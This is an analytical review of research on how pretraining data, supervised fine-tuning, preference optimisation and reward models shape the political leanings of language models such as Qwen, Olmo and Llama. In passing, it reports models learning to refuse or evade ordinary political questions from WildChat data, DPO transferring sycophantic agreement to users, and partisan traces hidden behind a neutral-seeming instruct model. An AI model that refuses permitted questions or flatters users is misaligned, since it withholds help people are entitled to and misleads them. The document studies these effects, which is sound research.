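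The arrangement of the points matters more than their number. A left-leaning text supports the first four policies and opposes the other four, and so does a left-leaning model. The eight points therefore form two clusters, which almost automatically produce a high correlation. Suppose the text's stances average about +0.5 on the first four policies and −0.5 on the rest, the model's average about +0.4 and −0.4, and all of them vary by about 0.15 within each cluster, with no relationship between text and model there. The correlation would still be about 0.9. Such a result shows that the text and the model both lean left, but not that the model's stances follow its corpus issue by issue.

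The method also cannot distinguish well between corpora. The four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997, although different teams assembled them. Falcon 2 would probably have matched Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. Choosing and filtering English web text differently seems to change its overall leaning very little, which may help explain why models from unrelated developers have similar politics. It also makes the leaning of English text a poor explanation for political differences between models.

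The post-training data leans the same way, which is the main obstacle to telling which stage determines a model's politics. Ceron and colleagues published counts of supporting and opposing documents for Olmo 2. If each stance is scored as supporting minus opposing documents, divided by their total, the main pretraining corpus correlates at about 0.93 with the SFT data and 0.99 with the preference data. A model would therefore closely match both the pretraining corpus and the SFT data whether it took all of its politics from SFT or none.

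The stages do differ in how one-sided their text is. In Olmo 2's main pretraining corpus, about four documents supported more environmental protection for every one that opposed it (1,513 to 376). In the SFT data, the ratio was about 34 to one (304 to 9). For Olmo 3, the SFT data took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight policies, and the preference data did so on three. The two camps disagree about whether a small amount of very one-sided text outweighs a huge amount of mildly one-sided text. Correlations can't settle this, and Ceron and colleagues describe theirs as associations, not causes.

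### The Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) has more data points and reports lower numbers. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Political scientists had already turned these cases into plain questions and put each one to at least 1,500 Americans, so the researchers could test whether models resemble their training text more than the public.

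They collected 30 answers per case from each of eight post-trained models. They also searched five public text corpora for keywords from each case, including the names of the parties, and had Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how much each document supported the court's decision. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human readers (a rank correlation of 0.68).

Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with their own pretraining corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. At the higher figure, the leaning of the text statistically accounts for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in the model's answers across cases. Both versions, and GPT-4o, matched three of the corpora significantly better than Democratic respondents, Republican respondents or the public as a whole. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed corpus, and at 0.48 with Democrats, a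 difference that could be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with its corpora, possibly because the researchers examined only English text.

You, Lee and colleagues also compared text with models and appear to have found even lower correlations. The only figures I could find are in a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, which reports a correlation of 0.56 between C4 and Llama 3.2 3B and a non-significant 0.40 between C4 and Gemma 3 4B.

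Similar corpora are a problem here too, because most of the models in the Supreme Court study correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, whether or not they had trained on them. GPT-4o did as well, though its training data isn't public. The comparison with the public is evidence against the explanation that models simply reflect average American opinion. It does little to rule out post-training, because the people who write and rank a chatbot's answers aren't a representative sample of Americans.

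Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues found no significant correlation between post-training data and Olmo's answers. But the supervised fine-tuning data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10, so the test could easily have missed one. They also cite Feng and colleagues for the view that post-training shifts models only slightly. I think this is a misreading, because the small shifts in that experiment came from continued pretraining on partisan text, and the experiment didn't involve turning a model into a chatbot.

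### The leaning of the base model

A better argument for pretraining than the average correlation is Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's base model already has the same political leanings as the later versions, and that post-training changes only the strength of those leanings. They also report that the correlation between text and model rises only from 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after SFT, and conclude that the two already matched at the end of pretraining.

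The small rise in correlation proves little. Correlation ignores scale, so it wouldn't have changed even if SFT had doubled the strength of every stance. The two figures also come from comparing the model with different texts, Dolmino 3 for the first and the SFT data for the second, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

The base model's political direction is much harder to attribute to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning hasn't happened yet. However, this evidence comes from a single model family, because only Olmo 3 has public data and checkpoints for every stage, and even there the developers deliberately put instruction data into midtraining. Base models also give weak and often unusable answers to political questions. The base models of Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 each took no significant stance on two of the eight policies. Pythia should be the clearest test, because its training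 corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020, before chatbot answers had spread across the web. It took no significant stance on four of the eight policies, and on immigration it leaned slightly towards tighter limits, against the balance of its corpus.

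## The case for post-training from comparisons of base and chat models

Pretraining text and post-training data often lean the same way, so a match between a model's politics and its pretraining text can't show which of the two produced them. Comparing a base model with its own chat version is better evidence, because any difference between their answers comes from post-training or from the test working differently on the two kinds of model. Bladon and Bent made this comparison for disputes between countries, and Aldahoul and colleagues made it for American politics. Both studies found most base models fairly close to neutral. The chat versions shifted a long way on American politics, but on China the size of the shift varied greatly between developers.

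### From an invented dispute to a score

Bladon and Bent (May 2026) tested seven base models and their chat versions in English, French and Chinese. Four of the developers are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI), two are American (Meta and Google) and one is French (Mistral).

Before the question, chat models get a sentence saying that both sides have a point but asking for one answer anyway. In the scenario of the downed military aircraft, suppose that China is country A and the United States is country B, and the model gives A a probability of 96% and B 3%. The log-odds for China are ln(0.96/0.03), or 3.47. The researchers then swap the countries, and the model gives China, now B, 90% and the United States 9%, for log-odds of 2.30. The average of the two, 2.88, is the model's score for China in this dispute. These probabilities are made up, but they give a score close to the real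 average for Qwen's chat model. A model that favored the letter A regardless of the country would score positive in one order and equally negative in the other, so its average would be zero.

The sign of the score should flip when the question is which country acted *less* justifiably. Bladon and Bent tested every scenario across the 14 models and three languages, and kept those where the sign flipped in at least 70% of the model and language combinations. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed. This low rate suggests that in many scenarios the wording or position of the answers mattered more than the countries did. The main result changes little with a stricter threshold of 90%, which leaves 18 scenarios. Qwen's chat model then scores +3.05 instead of +2.91.

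These are the English-language scores for China among the Chinese developers' models, with small differences due to rounding:

| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model is statistically indistinguishable from neutral (p = 0.15), while its chat model clearly favours China. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds of favouring China, calculated from its log-odds of 2.91. The base model's odds were 0.86 to 1, slightly against China, so the log-odds rose by 3.06 and the odds increased about 21-fold.

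Several checks suggest that the shift isn't an artifact of the prompt. It stayed above 3 points when both versions of Qwen were given the opening sentence, and when neither was. Three other wordings of the question produced the same favourite. The preference appeared in every category of dispute, ranging from +0.54 on technology to +4.95 on sovereignty. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut Qwen's score from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1 for China.

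The researchers also replaced the real countries with invented ones, so that the models had no facts about them to recall. Qwen's chat model rated Zhaodong, a Chinese-sounding name, highest (+0.88) and Bretherland, an English-sounding one, lowest (−1.03). Mistral's rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. Memorised arguments about China's actual disputes would not alone explain these ratings. The names may still call up associations from pretraining, and the researchers tested only chat models here, so the results show what triggers the preference but not when the models acquired it.

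The check closest to ordinary use is the least reassuring. When the chat models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen picked China and its opponents about equally often, mostly because it tended to choose whichever country was option B. Its log-odds for China at the point of answering were +0.84, or 2.3 to 1, far below the 18 to 1 of the main test. GLM went from almost neutral to −2.47, clearly against China. Six of the seven models still leaned the same way as before, as Bladon and Bent point out, but the strength of a leaning evidently depends a great deal on how one asks. They didn't run this version on the base models, so it can't confirm that post-training caused the shift.

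### Whether the shift follows the developer's country

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with its developer's country, which is towards China for Chinese developers and away from China for American and French ones. Mistral's chat model ended at −2.77, Google's Gemma at −1.01 and Meta's Llama at −0.96. The measure slightly favours the hypothesis, because a French model can become less favourable to China without becoming more French.

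Six out of seven families moving in the same direction is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test that accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but it uses the same seven observations, and most of the movement comes from Qwen and Mistral.

Yi is the exception, though it appeared to have moved towards China until the researchers corrected for a formatting problem. Its chat model often opens an answer with a bracket, as in "(A)", so the first token is often neither of the two answer letters. GLM's chat model begins every answer with a line break, so the two letters had almost no probability until the researchers supplied the line break themselves. When a shift is as small as Yi's, such formatting details can change how a developer is classified.

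Two of the base models are also doubtful. Mistral's almost never answered with either letter, so its starting point is close to meaningless. GLM's was an outlier on every statistic, and Bladon and Bent couldn't establish that it had received no post-training. Without these two families, four of the remaining five move in the expected direction, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. The case for post-training as a cause is strong for Qwen, but showing that developers' countries generally determine the direction would require data from many more families.

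A larger sample of developers gives reason to doubt that models are generally loyal to their developer's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese chat models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, varying the nationalities of the user and of the party who would lose out. When a request would only reduce someone's power, the odds of a refusal were about 17% lower if the target came from the United States or one of its allies than if it came from China or one of its allies. This bias ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models, although the researchers had expected it to follow the developer's country. The effect is small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. Declining to help a user is also different from judging a dispute, so this result and the earlier one could both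 be right.

The results also depend on the language of the prompt. Mistral's chat model favoured France only when prompted in French, which raised its score for France by 1.91 compared with English. Its bias against China almost disappeared in Chinese, going from −3.02 to −0.07. Qwen's chat model was less favourable to China in Chinese (+1.86) than in English (+3.09), the reverse of what Waight and colleagues found in American models. Across all seven families, the gap between Chinese and English prompts was no clearer in the chat models than in the base models (p = 0.66). Seven families are too few to prove that the gap predates post-training, but this result doesn't support the idea that post-training creates it.

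### What went into Qwen before post-training

Bladon and Bent assume Qwen was pretrained mainly on Chinese text. If so, its neutral base model would be a serious problem for the pretraining explanation, because training on a huge amount of Chinese writing would have produced no preference for China.

Alibaba's reports don't give the share of Chinese text in Qwen 2.5's pretraining data. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states only that "a significant portion" of the first Qwen models' data was in English and Chinese. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists about 30 languages without their shares, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a corpus of 18 trillion tokens with no breakdown by language. This is normal for the industry. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) reviewed the technical reports of Chinese open models and found little information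 about the languages in their pretraining data. People outside Alibaba therefore can't rule out that Qwen 2.5 was trained on more English than Chinese. Its base model shows only that this particular mixture produced no measurable preference on these questions, not that Chinese text has no effect.

According to the reports, Qwen's base model is also a less pure example of pretraining. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of the first two generations. For Qwen 2.5, it used Qwen2 chat models to filter the corpus and to write some of it, mainly text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. If Qwen2's chat models favoured China too, very little of that preference reached the new base model, which slightly strengthens the case that the decisive change came after pretraining.

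The test has other limits. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones. Claude, a language model with leanings of its own, translated the scenarios into French and Chinese. The invented disputes leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where Chinese developers are likely to intervene most, so the test may understate the effect of post-training on Chinese models. It also doesn't measure refusals, which are often the most visible result of post-training on those subjects.

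### American politics: from the centre to the strong Democrats

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans that covers abortion, climate, guns, immigration, policing and other issues. Each model said whether it supported or opposed a policy, answering as though it were an American voter. The researchers asked each question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and kept the most common answer.

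They combined the answers into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the dimension along which the survey's respondents differ most. Negative scores are Democratic and positive ones Republican. Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in 2022 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

All but one of the base models' scores fell within about a point of people who identified with neither party. The chat versions were much closer to strong Democrats. In 2022 they clustered around −2.75. In 2024 they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, while strong Democrats averaged −2.53. Qwen's base and chat scores differed most, by 3.4 points in 2022 and 3.0 in 2024. Falcon's differed by 2.9 and 2.4 points, and Llama's by 1.0 and 1.6.

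Llama moved least on the 2022 survey because its base model was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats and more than half as far from zero as the chat model. This is one result out of six, but it fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's base model already leaned left. So Aldahoul and colleagues are right to say that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the leaning, since some base models already had it.

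Post-training also made the answers more uniform. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. An even mix of liberal and conservative answers gives a variance of 1, and answers that all fall on one side give 0. The median voter came out at about 0.79 and strong partisans at 0.61, which correspond to roughly 73% and 81% of answers on the same side. The base models were at least as mixed as the median voter, while the chat models were about as consistent as strong partisans. A score near the centre therefore meant a jumble of liberal and conservative answers, not a set of moderate ones. (Whether such a jumble counts as having no political values is a separate question.)

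As in the test on China, one model had to be dropped because its base version couldn't handle the format. The base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever answer came first on every question. The other three gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. Some of the change between base and chat versions could come from role-play, since chat models are better at following an instruction to pretend to be a voter. But the instruction asks only for an American voter, and an accurate imitation of one would land near the middle of the electorate.

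Qwen 2.5 7B appears in both studies. Post-training made it strongly favourable to China in international disputes and brought its positions on American policy close to those of strong Democrats. Alibaba has no obvious reason to want the second shift. Falcon's developer is in the United Arab Emirates and Llama's is in the United States, yet their models moved to nearly the same position on American policy, so that shift needs an explanation that applies to all three. The shift towards China looks more specific to Alibaba, since no other Chinese developer's model moved nearly as far or ended up clearly in favour of China. The two shifts therefore seem to have different causes, and calling both a single "political bias" added by post-training would hide this.

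### Which step of post-training does it

Neither comparison shows which part of post-training is responsible. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 describes more than a million supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward model, but Alibaba didn't release a model from each step. The best evidence comes from researchers who do the post-training themselves.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies along the way. They measured the change in each stance between the start and end of a stage, which they call drift magnitude:

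drift = P(stance at the end) − P(stance at the start)

During SFT on WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the smaller Llama's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points (a drift of +0.38). Almost all of the change came in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, the synthetic instructions, barely changed neutrality (+0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

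The data explain the contrast. Among the examples that touched on the test's topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% gave a balanced discussion. The model had mostly learned from GPT-3.5 to avoid the question. Alpaca's "support" means agreeing with whatever the topic is, including both abortion and the death penalty, so it isn't a consistent ideology either. Some of what this study measures as values might be better described as evasiveness in WildChat and agreeableness in Alpaca.

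After SFT, the researchers applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, using two standard datasets of about 61,000 preference pairs each. The models' stances on most topics changed little, because the two answers in a pair usually express similar values.

However, Bhatia and colleagues' phrase "minimal to no value drift" is too strong. With one of the two collections, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. All three shifts are larger than the 0.15 that the paper gives as an example of Alpaca shaping values during SFT. Ordinary preference data can evidently move some stances quite far, even when nobody chose the pairs for their politics.

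To see what a real contrast would do, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Training with the supportive answer marked as better, and then separately with the opposing one, gave these changes in the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat:

| Method | Topic | Support, when preferred | Opposition, when preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
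| DPO | Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| DPO | Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| DPO | Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 |
| SimPO | Immigration | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| PPO | Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 |

DPO could move the model to almost complete support for abortion or almost complete opposition. The model was overwhelmingly neutral after SFT, so there was no opposing stance to overcome. On the death penalty, DPO moved the model much further towards opposition than towards support. This fits the researchers' explanation that DPO works best when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a reasonable probability. But it also means that SFT doesn't settle a model's values if later training data conflict with them strongly enough.

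PPO barely moved the model that started from WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for diverging from the SFT version. When the starting point was Alpaca, PPO moved some stances by as much as 0.54. But their appendix lists identical drift figures for a Llama and a Qwen model in that setting, which is almost certainly an error, so those numbers aren't reliable evidence either way. The finding that PPO preserves stances is secure only for models that started from WildChat.

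A more recent experiment controls the political mix of the data directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They rewrote about as many versions of the training questions as they needed, attached Democratic answers to some and Republican answers to the rest, and varied the proportion from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They then measured which party the trained model agreed with:

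agreement = Democratic matches ÷ (Democratic matches + Republican matches)

Every method exaggerated the majority in the training data, whether the researchers used SFT alone or followed it with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers), or both. Without exaggeration, training on 70% Democratic answers would give an agreement score of 0.7. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of only the most likely answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though they still followed the majority. The leaning also spread, more weakly, to questions the training hadn't covered.

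This suggests how a modest imbalance in post-training data could produce a strongly one-sided chatbot. Ceron and colleagues report that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about six to one in Olmo 3's SFT data. But real SFT data contain very few political examples, whereas every example in this experiment was an answer to a political question, so the effect is probably a different size in real post-training.

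Liu and colleagues agree with Bhatia and colleagues about the special role of SFT. They started with 11 versions of Llama that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data moved all of them back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and the researchers could undo a strong leaning with DPO only by using data with a clear majority of answers from the other side.

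Still, SFT isn't always the step that matters. Olmo 3's public checkpoints let other researchers check at which training step a behaviour appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options in the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3.1 was flat from the base model through SFT, then jumped at DPO. A sister model trained through the same sequence of steps never acquired the preference. The sister model's DPO pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, while the chat version's ranked answers in conversation, so the content of the pairs seems to matter more than the method. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that SFT roughly doubled the overall proportion of bias in the smaller Olmo 3, to 35.8%, but that DPO then raised it to 46.2% and reinforcement learning to 51.5%.

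Neither of these measures a political stance, but they show that a finding about SFT on WildChat and Alpaca can't be generalized to all post-training. In all the experiments, a model's answers change when the training data favor one kind of answer over another. SFT data nearly always do this because the model learns to imitate the example answers in full, while preference data do it only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in the relevant way.

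### Causes that need no political intent

A model could pick up a political leaning during post-training in several ways without the company intending it. The description of Qwen 2.5's post-training gives no sign of political aims, though a company might not advertise them. It covers mathematics, coding, long answers, tables and logical reasoning, and lists the aims of the reward model as truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing".

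One of the oldest suggestions is that a model picks up the opinions of the people who rate its answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the share of people in various groups who chose each one. Base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's later post-trained models were closest to those of liberals and well-educated, well-paid people.

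This shift roughly matched what OpenAI had disclosed about the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT. They were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all the models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the raters had caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't published the data or the raters' backgrounds for the models it sold.

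In the same study, OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-003 resembled every ideological group less than its base model, davinci, did. The match with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and the match with very conservative people fell about twice as far, from 0.772 to 0.661. The later model was therefore closest to liberals because their score fell the least, not because it simply moved to the left. The scores fell partly because the model often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, a level of agreement no group of people would show. AI21's post-trained model scored almost the same as its base model, so human feedback doesn't inevitably have this effect.

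Raters have less direct influence now that models write and judge much of the training data, but their influence can still pass from one model to another. The answers in Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, the model that Santurkar and colleagues found to be closest to liberals, and those in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and other versions of ChatGPT. A developer in any country who fine-tunes on such data is partly copying OpenAI's post-training. Liu and colleagues found that a political leaning can be passed on even when the data contain no opinions. They gave Llama models a political leaning, used them to answer ordinary tasks, and trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families on those answers. The smaller models picked up the leaning. This could help explain why Qwen, Falcon and Llama are so close on American politics, although nobody has traced their post-training data to a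 common source.

Preference pairs can also carry traits that no one intended. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, on the assumption that the large model's answer would be better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the DPO stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically, even though the pairs were neutral in that respect. If large models also differ from small ones in their politics, the same procedure could transfer that difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

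Training for truthfulness is a more surprising candidate. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that three publicly available reward models all scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topic. Because ordinary preference data mix many aims, they then trained reward models only on true and false statements, using four collections of facts and three sizes of Pythia, an openly documented base model. They tested these models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

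No more than about 2% of the facts in any collection were political, and the researchers removed those before training, so political content is unlikely to explain the bias. They also trained a very simple model that could learn only short sequences of words, to see whether true statements and left-leaning statements just share a style. This model reproduced the bias for only one of the four collections, which was written by language models, and the researchers left the cause open.

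The preference for the left was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and reversed on taxes and the death penalty. On climate, the left-leaning statement may often be closer to the scientific consensus, so a reward model that had learned to recognise accuracy might favour it. That wouldn't explain the preference on labour unions. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned during pretraining how politicised each topic is. In that case the leaning would come from both stages, because post-training would reward truth and the pretraining text would determine which political statements the model scores as true.

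The effect was also small. On the raw reward scale, the average preference for the left was about a tenth of that in the ordinary reward models, though the models' scales aren't strictly comparable. Fulay and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so no one knows how much of the leaning would reach a user. Rewarding truthfulness, which Alibaba's reward model was meant to do, could explain part of Qwen's shift towards the Democrats, but it seems much less likely to explain why Qwen came to favour China.

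## The view that post-training adjusts values the base model already holds

Post-training can change a model's political answers a great deal, but it starts from a model that already favours some answers over others. On a third view, a chat model's values are the base model's values plus an adjustment. Some researchers add that the adjustment is shallow, so the base model's leanings remain and can resurface. The mathematics of preference optimisation supports the idea of an adjustment quite directly. The evidence that the adjustment is shallow is more mixed, and much of it concerns safety or politeness rather than politics.

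### Base preference plus reward

In its usual form, reward-based fine-tuning balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal solution to this trade-off:

new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as a case of updating on evidence. The starting model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence that revises it. (They write exp(reward ÷ β), so a large β in their paper means a strong penalty.)

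To compare two answers to the same question, A and B, divide the formula for A by the formula for B. Z is the same for both and cancels. Taking the natural logarithm then turns the product into a sum:

final log-odds = base log-odds + β × (reward for A − reward for B)

Suppose a base model prefers answer A to answer B by 9 to 1, which is a log-odds of about 2.2. If the reward is the same for both answers, the chat model will still prefer A by 9 to 1. A reward difference worth −2.2 in log-odds would bring it to even odds, −4.4 would make it prefer B by 9 to 1, and +2.2 would strengthen its preference for A to 81 to 1. If the base model had no preference, −2.2 would be enough to make the chat model prefer B by 9 to 1. So if two developers apply the same reward to different base models, the gap in log-odds between their models doesn't change.

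This doesn't show that base models hold strong values, because the equation is true whatever the size of its two terms. For example, the shift on China that Bladon and Bent measured in Qwen came almost entirely from the adjustment. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, one can describe any model as a reward-tuned version of any other by working out the reward from the difference between them.

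The formula also leaves out much of real post-training. Its "base" is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) notes this for DPO, a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives from the same solution. Ordinary SFT has no penalty for moving away from the base model, and with enough examples and training it would reproduce the example answers whatever the base model had preferred. The formula therefore reflects a base model's preference only to the extent that SFT has left it in place, and Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT can change some stances a great deal.

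Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best solution is to put all the probability on the single answer with the highest reward, whatever the base model's preferences. Even with the penalty, training only approximates the best solution, which may be impossible to produce exactly with any setting of the model's weights.

A model can express the same political stance in many different answers, so calculating the odds that it supports a policy means adding up the formula over all supportive answers and, separately, over all opposing ones. The adjustment then depends on the average of exp(β × reward) within each group, weighted by how often the base model gives each answer. A reward for style alone can therefore change a political stance. For example, if a base model's supportive answers are more polite than its opposing ones, rewarding politeness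 will increase its support for the policy.

### What reward models inherit

The base model can also affect the reward. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model's scores may reflect preferences already present in the language model. Christian and colleagues tested this with ten leading open reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

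The researchers used exhaustive token search, which is possible because a model's vocabulary is finite. They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the results. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling might miss. In an earlier search, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

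To test whether the pattern was general, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends"). For these tests, the researchers scored only the nouns on the lists to save computing time.

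When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

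The language models showed the same split. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the pattern in both the instruct and pretrained versions. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 instruct models, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", relative to each other. The gap generally grew with model size. The pretrained versions provide the best evidence that the difference came from pretraining, because the reward models in the next experiment started from instruct versions, which Meta and Google had already post-trained.

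In that experiment, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. On the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. More data reduced the final gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to nearly close it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

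The reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap between it and Llama's didn't narrow at all during training on Skywork, and remained even with 106,000 pairs.

Around 100,000 preference pairs is more than either of the standard datasets Bhatia and colleagues used, and about two-thirds of what the Olmo 3 recipe uses. A developer with an ordinary amount of preference data could therefore end up with a reward model that still reflects the language model underneath. If the chat model comes from the same family, the base model's preference could affect it twice, through its starting point and through the reward. This is an inference, because Christian and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models. They trained only small reward models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and mostly studied single-word answers.

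A second list, which sorts words by five moral foundations, comes closer to party politics than these preferences among moral words do, since psychologists have used it to compare American liberals and conservatives. Liberals mainly value care and fairness, while conservatives also value authority, loyalty and sanctity. When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Each family thus combined a liberal foundation with at least one that is more typical of conservatives. But the models that ranked authority, loyalty and sanctity words higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst thing, so it's doubtful that these rankings reflect approval.

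Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in chat models, though they studied politeness. In their test, a person who thinks someone else's cake deserves, say, one star out of five has to comment on it. The model picks the comment from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". From many of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker would come across.

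The researchers fine-tuned two models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on two preference datasets with two methods (DPO and PPO), making eight combinations. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a dataset that rewards following instructions and telling the truth, made both models give more weight to being informative. Anthropic's dataset, which emphasises harmlessness, moved both towards kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama throughout, with either dataset and either method. The exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, which PPO brought to about the same value in all four of its combinations.

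Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to "the choice of base model and pretraining data", but both of their starting models were instruct versions, so the difference could just as well come from the post-training that Alibaba and Meta had already done. The experiment does show that one further round of preference optimisation usually shifts a model's existing values, but doesn't give different models the same values.

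### A partisan direction inside Llama

If post-training only adjusts the values a base model already holds, traces of those values should remain in the fine-tuned model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisan traces in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the internal states of its base and instruct versions.

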